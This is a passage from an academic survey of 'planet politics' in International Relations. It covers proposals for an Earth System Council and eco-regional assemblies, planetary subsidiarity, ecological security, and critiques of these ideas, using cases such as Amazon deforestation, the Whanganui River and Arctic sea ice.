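Burke and colleagues asked in 2016 whether the Amazon basin, the Arctic, the Antarctic and the Pacific should have the status of nations in the UN General Assembly. They also proposed an Earth System Council to warn of ecological dangers and act on them, as the Security Council is supposed to do for war. It would decide by majority vote, so no single state could block it, and its members would represent states, major ecosystems, groups of species and Earth system scientists.

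A few weeks later, The Conversation published a more specific version of the council, with 25 seats, 13 for elected states and 12 for "eco-regions". This version dropped the separate seats for groups of species, and scientists would brief the council but not vote. The council's resolutions would bind every UN member. It could refer disputes to the International Court of Justice or set up criminal tribunals, but it could not impose sanctions. Each eco-region would have its own democratic assembly, with a constitution devoted solely to preserving and repairing its ecology.

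Those assemblies became the basis of the whole design. *Across Species and Borders* (Burke and Fishel, 2020) proposed 15 of them, with "proxy guardians" to speak for non-human life. Interviewed for Sentient Media's *Animals Could Play a Pivotal Role in Climate Talks*, Fishel defended the change by arguing that existing bodies, including the UN climate summits, were missing their targets.

*Interspecies cosmopolitanism* (Burke, 2022) develops the philosophy further. Cosmopolitanism is the view that moral and political obligations extend beyond the state to all people. Burke would keep its commitment to human rights and also give ecosystems a right to flourish and persist. Immanuel Kant, a founder of modern cosmopolitanism, held that people should not be cruel to animals but may use them as means to human ends. Burke also adopts the sociologist Bruno Latour's term "actant" for anything that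 changes something else, whether or not it has a mind. In this sense, the virus that causes COVID-19 had power because it led governments around the world to close their borders in 2020.

A forest can thrive or decline, and the people and animals living in it have a stake in which happens. This is a better reason to give it a seat on a council than its power to change the Earth. Such power does not justify a seat, because an asteroid could change the Earth more than any forest, and nobody wants to give an asteroid representation.

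The fullest plan is in the 2024 book by Celermajer and colleagues. Each assembly would include delegates of the governments with territory in the region, representatives of Indigenous landowners, and elected proxies for the non-human world, who would campaign on their record of defending nature. A measure would need 65 per cent of the votes to pass. The council would still have 25 members, but 15 would come from the assemblies and 10 from states. In the 2016 version, the states could outvote the eco-regions if they voted together. With a simple majority rule, the assemblies' ambassadors could now pass a resolution that all ten state members opposed, but the book does not specify whether the council would use that rule or the assemblies' 65 per cent threshold.

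The proposed regions need more work. Celermajer and colleagues say that each has a broadly similar climate and a limited range of ecosystems, but one of the 15 combines Central and North America, from tropical rainforest to Canadian tundra. The list omits Central Asia and the Atlantic Ocean. Only states with territory in a region could join its assembly, which makes little sense for Antarctica, where most governments recognise no territorial claims and there is no permanent population to elect representatives. Rajan's similar proposal for the Great Transition Initiative avoids some of these problems. Because ecosystem boundaries are hard to draw, Rajan would create councils for types of ecosystem wherever they occur, without assigning the councils territories.

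Creating the council would also mean amending the UN Charter, which requires the approval of two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States could therefore block it alone. Celermajer and colleagues propose some reforms that avoid this obstacle. The UN could appoint a High Commissioner for the Biosphere, comparable to its High Commissioner for Refugees. Independent inspectors could check how countries carry out their biodiversity plans, as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material. Neither reform would override a government, so both would be easier to achieve but less useful against a government determined to resist.

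### The Ecology Politic

*The Ecology Politic* (Burke and Fishel, 2025) combines this work into a theory of the state. The title plays on "the body politic", the image of a political community as a single body, which Burke and Fishel think has only ever included humans. They want a community whose basic purpose is to protect the planet's ecosystems. The manifesto blamed capitalism and the state separately, but the book treats them as bound together in a state that was built on colonial extraction and still depends on it.

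Under what Burke and Fishel call the "sovereign ban of nature", states and companies may own, use and sell non-human life, but it has no legal or political standing of its own in international law. The phrase echoes the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who wrote about rulers placing people outside the law's protection while keeping them in their power. A forest is in a similar position if a ministry can auction its timber and nobody can go to court on the forest's behalf. "Ban" is too strong a word for species that treaties such as CITES protect, although they still lack standing.

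Burke and Fishel propose a form of environmental constitutionalism. *Demystifying Environmental Constitutionalism* (Bookman, 2024) explains the general idea as writing environmental concerns into a country's supreme law, often as a right to a healthy environment, because ordinary statutes seem too weak. Burke and Fishel would do this for world order as a whole, making the flourishing of ecosystems part of its founding rules rather than a policy the next government could drop.

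Bookman doubts that the wider movement has a clear agenda, and warns that it transfers decisions from voters to judges. The elected assemblies that Burke and Fishel propose would partly address this concern. But if an assembly's constitution were devoted solely to ecology, voters could choose only how to pursue a goal that someone else had set. The assembly could debate where to replant a forest, for example, but could not give up part of it for a road to a hospital.

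The early reception has been mostly friendly. On the book's cover, the political theorist Robyn Eckersley calls it the most thorough ecological rethinking of the social contract she has read, though publishers print only favourable endorsements. Participants in *Planetary Politics*, a 2025 session at the British International Studies Association's conference, discussed whether an ecology politic is "possible or desirable" at all. In April 2026 Dipra Sarkhel and Dibyendu Sahana reviewed the book in the journal *Critical Inquiry*. They admired its case against gradual reform but thought its discussion of the Earth System Council risked becoming abstract. They excused this because they thought Burke and Fishel were right not to water down their proposals to make them manageable. This is generous, because a council needs a budget and a way of dealing with members who ignore it, and specifying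 these would not make the idea less radical.

Burke and Fishel also argue that efforts to solve the crisis fail because they rely on the institutions that caused it. But their own plan depends on governments to amend the UN Charter, send delegates and give up some of their power to make law.

### Planetary subsidiarity

Blake and Gilman work at the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, and wrote *Children of a Modest Star* more for political leaders than for scholars. Sluga, Dalby and colleagues (2025) debated the book in *H-Diplo Roundtable XXVI-24*, on a forum for historians of diplomacy. The reviewers included Dalby and Fishel, who wrote the manifesto with three others, and Blake and Gilman replied.

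Subsidiarity is the principle that the smallest unit able to handle a matter should govern it. Blake and Gilman extend it to the whole planet. Rotterdam and Jakarta both face flooding, but Rotterdam can afford engineering works that Jakarta cannot, so each city should plan its own defences. Neither the cities nor their countries can decide how much carbon dioxide the atmosphere may safely hold, so that decision would go to a planetary body. National governments would lose powers to both planetary agencies and local governments.

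Each planetary agency would have a single task, so this would not amount to a world government. Blake and Gilman took the approach from David Mitrany, who argued in 1943 that international bodies should form around particular jobs instead of territories. They sketch two such bodies, a Planetary Atmospheric Steward and a Planetary Pandemic Agency. Fishel describes the first as combining the scientific knowledge of the IPCC with a power to enforce limits. The second would have the authority that the World Health Organization (WHO) lacks. Dalby recalls that during the COVID-19 pandemic the WHO deferred to governments to keep its access to their countries, which hampered its investigations and its coordination of the response.

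Scientists would run the agencies, using data about the Earth from satellites, sensors and computer models. Blake and Gilman call for "empowering technocracy". Fishel regards their plan as complementary to the one she and Burke have drawn up, but she and Burke would give final authority to elected representatives of nature, while Blake and Gilman would give it to appointed experts.

Blake and Gilman acknowledge that they do not know who would appoint the experts, who would pay for the agencies, or what would happen if a government refused to comply. A friend of theirs kept asking "Where are the guns?", a question about enforcement.

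Dalby also objected that local control can suit property developers and petty tyrants, who may destroy a small wetland on which birds from several continents depend. Blake and Gilman replied that subsidiarity deals with this, because authority should move to a larger unit whenever a smaller one fails to keep the planet habitable and let its species flourish. But someone has to decide whether the smaller unit has failed. It will seldom find itself at fault, and if the larger unit decides instead, local governments keep their powers only as long as the larger unit approves of the results.

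Sabine Selchow, a researcher at the European University Institute, made the most basic objection. She draws on the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who saw climate change as a product of modern society's success. In his account, nation-states, industry and the calculation of acceptable risks delivered growth, which produced damage that the same institutions cannot control. Beck called them "zombie institutions" because they persist after the conditions in which they made sense have gone. On this view, Blake and Gilman treat a new kind of problem as a larger version of an old one. Their agencies might control pandemics and emissions but leave in place the way of life that causes them, and could even prolong it. Selchow thinks the urgent task is to find a new language for the planet before designing institutions to govern it. David Chandler, Erika Cudworth and Stephen Hobden had already made a related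 criticism of the manifesto.

Blake and Gilman answered that they wanted to use the ideas of thinkers such as Latour, even if that meant distorting them. "Practicality rather than purity is our ambition," they wrote. They noted that Latour's proposed "Parliament of Things", which would give non-humans a political voice, had not reduced emissions, and complained that Selchow had ignored their invitation to suggest other institutions.

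The complaint is not quite fair, since Selchow recommends work by Ulrich Brand and colleagues on how societies might agree to limit themselves. The Atmospheric Steward hasn't reduced any emissions either, and a critic can be right about a problem without having a solution. But Selchow never shows that the old institutions must reproduce the damage, and there is evidence on both sides. After governments banned the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. This is the kind of backfiring Beck described. But in 2016, governments amended the same ozone treaty to phase down hydrofluorocarbons too.

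### Forest clearing in the Amazon

Suppose satellites show that forest clearing in the Brazilian Amazon has doubled in a year. Ranchers cleared some of the land illegally and the rest with permits, since Brazilian law lets most landowners there clear up to a fifth of their property.

| | Present order | Assemblies and council | Planetary subsidiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Brazil; other states can protest, offer money or restrict trade | An Amazon Basin assembly, the Earth System Council and prosecutors for ecocide | The Atmospheric Steward sets a limit, and national and local governments decide how to meet it |
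| Who votes | Brazilian voters and legislators | Governments, Indigenous landowners and elected proxies for nature | Nobody on the limit itself, which experts set; local and national voters on the means |
| Who enforces | Brazilian police, environmental agents and courts | Unspecified, apart from courts and referral to the Security Council | Unspecified |

No treaty obliges Brazil to stop deforestation. States have a recognised right to exploit their own natural resources, subject to a weak duty not to harm other countries. Poorer countries fought for this right so that they could control foreign companies. Celermajer and colleagues would replace it with a right to regulate foreign investment, which would keep that protection without giving governments a right to fell their forests. Under the Paris Agreement, Brazil sets its own target. Reviews under the biodiversity convention must be "non-intrusive"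 and "non-punitive". Eight Amazon countries have a cooperation treaty, but their decisions must be unanimous. Stopping deforestation therefore depends on Brazil's government, which can act quickly by sending in agents, seizing cattle and cancelling permits.

An Amazon Basin assembly would include neighbouring countries, among them France, which governs French Guiana. Celermajer and colleagues do not say how many seats each group would have, though the outcome would depend on it. In an assembly of 100 members, 65 votes would pass a measure and 36 would block it. If governments held 40 seats, they could vote together to block measures against ranchers. If they held 20, the other members could ban all clearing even if every government in the region objected. It is also unclear who could elect nature's proxies, or who would disqualify a candidate who promised more pasture.

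If the assembly voted for a ban, its resolution would at first have only moral force. Celermajer and colleagues expect assemblies to gain the power to make binding law later, once governments agree to pool their authority as members of the European Union (EU) do. The EU shows that this can work. In 2017 its highest court ordered Poland to stop logging in the ancient Białowieża Forest and threatened a fine of at least €100,000 a day, and the logging stopped. But Poland had access to a single market and billions in EU funds to lose, and an Amazon assembly would have nothing similar to withhold from Brazil.

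The Earth System Council could then order Brazil to act. If Brazil refused, the council could refer the matter to the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto a response. A prosecutor in The Hague might charge the ranchers with ecocide. Ranchers with permits could argue that their clearing was lawful. The prosecutor would then have to prove that it was wanton, unless states had adopted the stricter definition that Celermajer and colleagues prefer. Brazilian officers would have to make the arrests because the court has no police.

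Blake and Gilman's Steward would set a limit on emissions and leave Brazil's federal, state and town governments to decide how to stay within it, including which trees to save. But a carbon limit protects a forest only as a store of carbon. A landowner who replaced cleared jungle with fast-growing eucalyptus would recover some of the carbon but almost none of the wildlife. Blake and Gilman's principle leaves room for a separate biodiversity agency, though the two agencies they sketch deal with the atmosphere and disease. If Brazil ignored the limit, Blake and Gilman would also face the problem of enforcement that their friend raised by asking about the guns.

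Governing the Amazon forest across borders has some support in the region. Celermajer and colleagues describe a proposed corridor of protected land from the Andes to the Atlantic, covering 2.7 million square kilometres and 2,003 Indigenous territories. About 400 Indigenous groups back it, as do officials from the environment and foreign ministries of nine countries. Military and mining interests oppose it. However, a conservation corridor would require governments to give up much less than an assembly with the power to make law.

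Ecuador has gone further by itself. In 2014 activists and scholars held an unofficial tribunal in Lima, which found that drilling for oil in Yasuní National Park violated the rights of nature. Nine years later Ecuadorians voted to stop the drilling. Celermajer and colleagues cite the vote as a sign that such tribunals can matter, and the publicity may well have helped. But it was Ecuador's constitution that made the referendum binding, and the government still missed the one-year deadline for closing the oilfield.

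### The Whanganui River

New Zealand already has a law under which people speak for an ecosystem. The Te Awa Tupua Act of 2017 recognises the Whanganui River as a living whole that runs from the mountains to the sea, and gives it the rights and duties of a legal person. The Act settled claims that Māori communities along the river had pursued since the nineteenth century. Two people act as the river's "human face". Māori with interests in the river nominate one, and the government nominates the other. Earth Law Center's *Earth Defenders Launch “One Vote for Nature” Campaign* presents this arrangement as a model for giving nature seats in legislatures.

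The river's representatives can go to court in its name, and officials who make decisions affecting the river must take its status into account. Blake and Gilman, in their reply to the reviewers, describe the river as a member of the body that manages its catchment, taking part in every discussion and decision. They concede that Māori communities did not get everything they asked for, and call the result a local compromise that "seems to work". Under this compromise, the act left existing private property rights in place and did not give the river ownership of its water, so a hydroelectric scheme could keep diverting part of the flow from the river's headwaters.

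In *A global ecological democracy*, Burke sees the river's legal personhood as a step towards a democracy of many species. It answers the complaint that nobody can represent an ecosystem. The guardians cannot consult the river, but they can learn what harms it, and some of them come from communities that have lived beside it for centuries. Colombia has adapted the idea for the Atrato River, where a group that decides democratically has replaced the community's single representative.

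New Zealand had conditions that the Amazon lacks. One parliament passed the law, its ordinary courts uphold it, and the communities concerned had a long-standing claim against a government that was willing to settle. The state created the river's legal personality and could in principle take it away. An assembly for the Amazon would have to speak for hundreds of peoples in nine countries, with no parliament above them to decide who its members should be.

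Burke's other example, the Ganges, shows what can happen without such a settlement. In March 2017 a court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the river a legal person and made state officials its guardians. The state government appealed, asking among other things whether its officials would have to pay damages when the river flooded, and India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July.

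## Security scholars who would protect ecosystems instead of states

Governments would have to create councils for nature and laws against ecocide. Security policy already exists, and governments give it money, staff and emergency powers that environment ministries seldom get. Some scholars would therefore keep security policy but change its purpose. They ask what it should protect, from what, who should protect it, and how. Most IR scholars have taken the state to be the "referent object", the thing that a security policy protects.

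### The environment as a cause of war

Security scholars took up the environment towards the end of the Cold War. Harrington traces this interest to Richard Ullman, who argued in 1983 that governments preoccupied with military threats were ignoring other dangers that might do more harm. Many of the writers who followed were still mainly interested in war. In "The Coming Anarchy" (1994), the journalist Robert Kaplan warned that environmental decay would help break up weak states. These writers were concerned with water and farmland because people might fight over them, and they still saw the state as what needed protecting.

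In a 2003 report for the Pentagon, Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall considered what abrupt climate change would mean for the United States and suggested that the country might strengthen its borders against people displaced by it. That policy treats the victims of warming as the danger and does nothing about the warming. Rethinking Security's *Nature peace and security* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a British assessment of nature and security, arguing that people who hear of a threat protect themselves before they tackle its cause.

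Lövbrand and colleagues show how far writers on the Anthropocene have moved from this approach. They sorted the 52 articles in their review by what the writers wanted to secure and whom they trusted to do it.

- In the "endangered world", the thing to protect is the whole system that supports life on Earth. Scientists assess the danger, and stronger international institutions, with the United Nations at the centre, coordinate the response.
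- In the "entangled world", human and natural processes are so mixed that nobody can shield people from a nature outside them. Security means living peacefully with other species. The 2016 manifesto belongs here.
- In the "extractivist world", the danger is an economy that needs a constant supply of cheap fossil fuel. Writers in this group put their hopes in social movements and local experiments, and distrust technical solutions.

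The "endangered world" articles make the biosphere the object of protection but still leave most of the protecting to states. Lövbrand and colleagues add that the categories overlap and that most of the writers seem to be environmental scholars from the global North.

### Danger without an enemy

Simon Dalby, who co-wrote the manifesto, has studied where the danger comes from for longer than most. Throughout his work, he argues, as the manifesto does, that states and companies are changing the physical setting of world politics. A company that builds a coal power station, for example, affects future sea levels at the world's ports. Lövbrand and colleagues cite a 2014 article in which he calls the ecological crisis a problem of production, and a 2013 article in which he says that the rich, industrial part of humanity is determining what kinds of lives others can live.

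This makes deterrence useless against the danger. A state deters an enemy by threatening to strike back, but it has nobody to threaten when the danger comes from its own power stations, cars and farms. Scott Hamilton, another writer in the sample, describes the aim of security in the Anthropocene as "securing oneself from oneself". Dalby proposes rapid social change that takes fossil fuels out of the economy.

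Dalby's argument is true of rich societies as a group but not of each one separately. Norway produces about 0.1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and the atoll state of Tuvalu produces almost none. No hostile commander directs the danger they face, as Dalby has shown, but nearly all of it comes from abroad. Neither country can make itself safe by reforming its own economy. Both have to persuade others to act, which is the problem of cooperation under anarchy that IR scholars have long studied.

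In recent work including *Anthropocene Geopolitics* (2020) and *Rethinking Environmental Security* (2022), Dalby treats the planet as the context for security policy, meaning the conditions that policymakers take for granted, such as the sea level for which a navy designs a port. In his contribution to the roundtable by Sluga and colleagues, he argues that many institutions still rest on outdated assumptions about these conditions. He wants people to see human societies as participants in a changing biosphere rather than as something sitting on top of it. He also sees territorial sovereignty as an obstacle, and recalls that mutual suspicion defeated the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control.

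A government can accept the Anthropocene as the new context for security without accepting Dalby's politics. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that Angela Merkel spoke about the Anthropocene at the Munich Security Conference in 2019, when she was Germany's chancellor. An admiral who moves a base to higher ground also takes the changing planet seriously, but is still defending a state. Dalby makes the stronger claim that the economy supporting the base contributes to the flooding. This gives the admiral's government a reason to cut emissions, although the cuts won't reduce flooding at the base unless other governments make them too.

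### Care and worlds

Harrington puts more weight on how people think. He calls the habit of treating humans as separate from the rest of the world "Holocene thinking", and wants IR scholars to study how the two are entangled. They could still study war and survival. A study of soldiers, for example, would cover the drones, drugs and animals that armies depend on, and the vegetation they destroy.

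Harrington admits that mass extinction is hard to act on, because it consists of many processes, some of them centuries long, and no government plans on that scale. His practical example is the Svalbard seed vault, which opened in the Norwegian Arctic in 2008 as a reserve against disasters. Only seven years later, a seed bank that had operated in Syria made the first withdrawal, asking for 130 of its 325 boxes back because of the civil war. The vault is an odd choice for an argument against state-centred thinking, because Norway's government owns it. It would also do little for the wild species at the centre of his article, since it mostly holds the seeds of food crops.

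Harrington and the criminologist Clifford Shearing then developed an account of security as care in *Security in the Anthropocene* (2017). The word "security" comes from a Latin term for being without care, or free from worry. Harrington and Shearing argue that nobody can be free from worry when the dangers come from connections people cannot cut, such as their dependence on soil and climate. People have to look after those connections instead. Feminist philosophers had already described care as the continual work of maintaining and repairing the world people live in. On a flood-prone coast, a government that thought in terms of care would keep paying people to tend the salt marsh that slows the waves, even after it had built a sea wall.

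Care describes maintenance well but conflict less well. Stopping a developer from draining a marsh, for example, may take a court order and the police. People also tend to care most about those closest to them. A government could claim that it uses border guards to care for its citizens, so Harrington and Shearing need a further argument about who deserves care and how much.

In "Only Human?" (2014), Audra Mitchell proposes a "worldly" security whose referent object is worlds, meaning the webs of relations in which people, other beings and things exist together. Harrington uses Mitchell's word "mundicide" for harm that may end such worlds.

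On Russia's Yamal peninsula, Nenets herders live with reindeer that dig through the snow for lichen. In November 2013, rain fell there and froze into a hard crust, and about 61,000 reindeer starved. A count of human deaths would miss most of this harm, and so would a list of endangered species, because reindeer survive in large numbers elsewhere. Mitchell's approach draws attention to the herders' loss of a life built around particular animals and pastures. However, Yamal also has some of the world's largest gas fields, and the towns that serve them are worlds in the same sense, so the idea of a world does not determine which should take priority.

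### McDonald's ecological security

Matt McDonald has done most to turn these ideas into something a government could use. He starts from a dispute over "securitisation", the Copenhagen School's term for presenting an issue as a matter of survival in order to justify emergency measures. Some environmentalists want climate change treated this way because security issues get attention and money. Their critics fear that it will bring in soldiers and bypass ordinary politics. In *Ecological Security*, McDonald (2017) argues that both sides attach too much importance to the label. He thinks the effects depend on whose security a government means to protect, and he compares four answers.

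| | National | International | Human | Ecological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to protect | The state's territory and sovereignty | International society and its stability | People's lives, livelihoods and choices | The resilience of ecosystems |
| From what | Conflict and pressure on borders | Humanitarian crises, displacement and war | Direct effects of climate change on people | Direct effects of climate change on ecosystems |
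| Who acts | The state, perhaps with its armed forces | Mainly international institutions | States, international institutions and civil society | Anyone able to cause or prevent harm |
| How | Adaptation | Mitigation and adaptation | Mainly mitigation | Urgent mitigation, with some adaptation |

Mitigation means limiting climate change, chiefly by cutting emissions, and adaptation means adjusting to its effects. McDonald defines resilience as the capacity of ecosystems to sustain life and keep their structure and functions through disturbance and change. He believes that protecting this resilience would also protect the most vulnerable, by which he means poor populations, future generations and other living things.

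McDonald's 2021 book, also called *Ecological Security*, defines the vulnerable as beings especially exposed to climate change that lack the means to adapt and have no real say in the decisions that may harm them. It assigns responsibility to those who knowingly add to the harm and to those able to reduce it. States would therefore keep a large role, unlike in the plan for an Earth System Council. In an endorsement on the publisher's page, Dalby praises the book for escaping "the constraints of traditional forms of security thinking".

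The Center for Climate & Security's *Preparing for Ecological Disruption* (2024) uses "ecological security" differently from McDonald, to mean the study of how damage to nature raises risks to global security. On that definition, a collapsing fishery matters because hungry people may riot or fishing fleets may clash. McDonald would count the collapse as a loss of security even if it led to no unrest or conflict.

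Ecological and human security would often lead to the same policy, since both put emission cuts first. They differ when a policy would benefit living people but harm other species or later generations. Suppose a poor country could feed more of its people by draining a wetland. A government committed to human security might approve the project if it found the residents new homes. Under ecological security, it would also have to consider the birds, the fish and people not yet born, and it might refuse. McDonald's approach is distinctive mainly in hard cases like this one, so it needs a good way of deciding them.

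Making ecosystems rather than states the object of security does not necessarily keep soldiers out of it. Rita Floyd, writing with Austin, Chandler and colleagues in *At the crossroads* (2024), argues that the climate crisis may justify extraordinary measures short of war, including sanctions and the use of drone strikes to destroy loggers' equipment. Lunstrum, Massé and colleagues conclude in *Demilitarizing Conservation* that the growing use of military methods in national parks violates human rights and threatens conservation itself. McDonald wants dialogue and humility to guide his version of ecological security, partly so that it never becomes repressive or hostile to people. These conditions are sensible, but a general could adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems without them.

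### Melting sea ice

Arctic sea ice in September, when it is at its smallest, covered about 40 per cent less area in 2010–2019 than in 1979–1988, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. *Arctic ecosystem governance as a security concern* (2026), from UiT The Arctic University of Norway, lists new shipping routes, possible seabed mining and a heavier military presence among the changes in the region. It also warns of food insecurity, damage from thawing permafrost, and covert attacks on infrastructure. Norway borders Russia and earns much of its income from oil and gas, so it is a good case for comparing what the rival ideas of security would recommend.

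A Norwegian government concerned only with national security would ask who will use the open water. It would buy patrol ships and submarines, guard its seabed cables and defend its rights on the continental shelf. It might also license more drilling. Norway became Europe's main gas supplier after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and its allies have good reason to want that supply to continue.

If the same government adopted McDonald's ecological security, it would aim to protect the ice and the life that depends on it. Algae grow on the underside of the ice and feed small animals, which feed fish, seals and eventually polar bears. Cutting emissions would come first, and most of the cuts would have to happen far from the Arctic. Norway could help by refusing new oil and gas projects, since burning the fuel it exports releases roughly ten times as much greenhouse gas as it emits at home. In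 the Arctic, it would keep ships away from breeding grounds and press for cleaner shipping fuel, because soot darkens the ice and makes it melt faster.

Both kinds of government might support keeping fishing fleets out of the newly open sea. In 2018 ten parties, including Russia, China and the United States, signed an agreement not to begin commercial fishing in the central Arctic Ocean until scientists know more about it.

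The two programmes conflict most sharply over gas. More Norwegian gas makes Europe less dependent on Russia now but also adds to the warming that melts the ice. If Norway stopped drilling, its customers might buy from someone else, and the climate would then gain less than the Norwegian figures suggest. McDonald's approach gives Norway a reason to accept a loss for the sake of ecosystems, but it offers no way to heat German homes next winter. Cutting emissions would not stop a saboteur from damaging a cable either, so a government that took ecological security seriously would still need some of the ships.

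When Arctic states set up the Arctic Council in 1996, they excluded military security from its work so that governments could cooperate on the environment. In *Considering ecological security from the perspective of Arctic ecosystemic politics*, Wilson Rowe (2023) points out that this cooperation already rested on the idea of a single, connected ecosystem, although it fell well short of what McDonald has in mind. Wishnick and Carlson (2022) describe how the invasion of Ukraine paused the council's work, interrupted scientific work with Russia and drew attention away from climate change. The council's working groups returned to limited online meetings in 2024.

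The programmes that monitored the Arctic ecosystem depended on relations between governments, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to put ecosystems ahead of states. States can also gain power from an ecosystem. In *Ecosystemic politics*, Wilson Rowe (2021) studies the side effects when states claim to speak for the nature next to them. Norway's position on the Arctic coast, for instance, helps it to claim more say over the ocean than a distant country has, even if the distant country's weather also depends on the ice. Wilson Rowe presents these difficulties as obstacles to ecological security but does not take them as proof that it is impossible.

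### Deciding which ecosystem to keep

McDonald wants ecosystems to sustain life and also to keep their structure, but in the Arctic these aims increasingly conflict. The growth of microscopic plants in the Arctic Ocean rose by 57 per cent between 1998 and 2018, as more light reached the water and more nutrients became available. But with less ice, the ocean is also becoming a different ecosystem, in which southern fish and killer whales spread north while animals that depend on ice lose their habitat. Since "resilience" can mean either saving the old Arctic or helping a new one to work well, someone has to decide which of these ecological security should aim for.

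Engineers have proposed ways to save the ice, for example by pumping seawater onto it in winter so that it freezes thicker. McDonald does not rule out geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as a stopgap. He sees three problems with it:

- people who want to go on burning fossil fuels often promote it;
- it encourages hopes of a single technical cure;
- nobody can be sure what it would do to something as complicated as an ecosystem.

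The needs of the vulnerable also conflict. In 2021 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that wind farms on the Fosen peninsula violated the rights of Sámi people who herd reindeer there. The turbines reduce the need for fossil fuels, which helps ecosystems and future generations everywhere, but they stand on winter pasture that a small Indigenous community uses now. McDonald includes all three among those whom security should protect.

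McDonald replies that other approaches face similar problems. Defence planners have to choose which weapons to buy without knowing where the next war will start. Peacekeepers have to apply general principles in places they barely understand. He would leave the details to local knowledge and debate. He also notes that accepted ideas of security have changed before, as when governments came to treat sovereignty as a responsibility to protect their people.

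This works as an answer to uncertainty, but it is weaker on conflicts of interest. Under national security, a government sets priorities by putting its own citizens first. That rule is harsh, and McDonald gives good reasons to reject it, but it settles disputes. His own principles recognise the claims of many more beings without ranking them, so a minister could apply them conscientiously and still not know whether to take down the turbines.

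Other critics distrust the word "resilience", which governments have used to tell people to cope with hardship instead of dealing with its causes. McDonald answers that the fault lies in how governments pursue resilience. His emphasis on mitigation supports this answer, because cutting emissions deals with a cause of hardship.

### Humans and nature, still apart

In "Security in the Anthropocene: Environment, Ecology, Escape" (2017), Madeleine Fagan makes the more basic objection that scholars who try to overcome the division between humans and nature still rely on it. Saying that people must protect ecosystems already separates people, as protectors, from ecosystems. Lövbrand and colleagues draw on her point that the Anthropocene makes humans seem all-powerful and insignificant at once. If so, it is unclear who "we" are when someone says that we must save the planet.

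McDonald is open to this criticism. In *Climate Change and Security*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, he faults the human security approach for separating humanity from the ecological conditions of its existence. Yet in his own scheme people act on behalf of ecosystems, which preserves much of that separation.

Harrington offers a good reply to Fagan when he writes that nature and human society are neither the same nor wholly different. Farmers depend on the soil and change it every year, but they can still tell themselves apart from it when deciding who should use less fertiliser. Protecting ecosystems requires no sharper distinction than that. Harrington undermines this reply elsewhere by saying that the concepts of self and other "fade away" and that everything is simultaneously human and natural, an overstatement that the manifesto shares. Fagan's argument is therefore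 strongest against scholars who claim to have abolished the division, and weaker against a policy that needs only a working distinction between people and a reef.

### A secular story of the end times

In "Governing the End Times?" (2020), Delf Rothe reads planet politics as a secular form of eschatology, the part of theology that deals with the last things. In the Christian story, human sin leads to a final catastrophe, but the faithful can still be saved if they change their ways. Rothe finds a similar pattern in writing on the Anthropocene, with ecological collapse in place of the Last Judgement.

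Much in the manifesto supports his argument. Its subtitle announces the end of IR, and it presents people as guilty of the coming disaster and able to escape it only through a change of heart. Such a story is politically dangerous because it favours whoever promises to prevent the end. If collapse is always just ahead, a government can present objections to its plans as a luxury.

A warning can follow a religious pattern and still be true. Harrington also departs from that pattern. He rejects the habit, inherited from writing on nuclear war, of imagining one sudden catastrophe for everyone, and instead describes many extinctions that happen slowly and unequally. Gradual loss, unlike a last judgement, leaves time to argue and change course. The manifesto is harder to defend, because it exaggerated the speed of several changes and used that speed to justify its demands.

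Rothe does not conclude that scholars should stop raising the alarm. In his introduction to the forum by Austin and colleagues, he notes that critics once worried security agencies would take too much interest in climate change. Now that defence ministries are turning back to great-power rivalry, he also sees a risk that governments will ignore or play down the effects of climate change.

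## Radical critics: global management without politics

Chandler, Cudworth and Hobden, three scholars at London universities, had objected to the manifesto on political grounds before Rothe did. Their article, *Anthropocene, Capitalocene and Liberal Cosmopolitan IR*, described planet politics as a programme of global management that shuts out political argument. *Millennium* published it in early 2018 together with "Defending Planet Politics", a reply by Levine, Fishel and colleagues (2017) that had appeared online the previous December.

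The critics are to the left of the manifesto and share much of its starting point. Chandler and colleagues accept that the ecological crisis could threaten civilisation, that IR is badly equipped to deal with it, and that burning coal does great damage. Burke and colleagues had cited Cudworth and Hobden's book *Posthuman International Relations* (2011) as an example of the new awareness they hoped for. Both sides also draw on Donna Haraway and Claire Colebrook, two theorists who question the special status of human beings. The two sides disagree about whether to build new institutions.

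### Who caused the crisis

Near the start of the manifesto, Burke and colleagues wrote that "we need not focus on who is responsible" and urged people to adapt to the world they had created. Chandler and colleagues compare this to catching water from a leaking roof without mending the hole. People don't have to give anything up if nobody asks who did the damage. Adaptation can then mean better flood defences for people in Britain while people elsewhere flee drought.

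Chandler and colleagues prefer the name "Capitalocene", which blames capitalism for the crisis instead of humanity in general. They cite *Fossil Capital* (2016) by Andreas Malm, a historian of the steam engine. Malm argues that British cotton manufacturers turned to steam in the early nineteenth century while water power was still plentiful and often cheaper. Steam let them build mills in towns, where they could find workers and replace troublesome ones. On this account, a small class of owners chose coal for their own reasons, and most people then alive had no say. Chandler and colleagues want scholars to explore economic democracy and "de-development", a deliberate reduction in what rich societies produce and consume.

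In reply, Levine and colleagues defend the word "Anthropocene" because it places human politics within geological processes and timescales. The two names can coexist, since one describes a change in the Earth and the other assigns blame for it. Chandler and colleagues themselves agree with Haraway that the era needs more than one name, and they admit that communist Russia and China also exploited people and damaged nature. Soviet planners, for example, drained most of the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton, so ending capitalism might be necessary but would not be enough.

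The manifesto's sentence about responsibility is as bad as the critics think, but it is unrepresentative. Elsewhere Burke and colleagues condemn the power of energy companies, banks and industrial farming. They describe communities from the Niger Delta to Bangladesh that live in "sacrifice zones", and a world divided by unequal consumption and responsibility. Chandler and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the manifesto leaves out global inequality.

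The critics' case is stronger on the remedies. A coal treaty and an Earth System Council would leave the ownership of energy companies and the distribution of wealth much as they are. The proposed crimes against biodiversity would at least punish some of the people responsible, though only after the damage. Readers who accept that "we have a capitalism problem" will find no proposal to change capitalism.

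### Cosmopolitanism after Iraq

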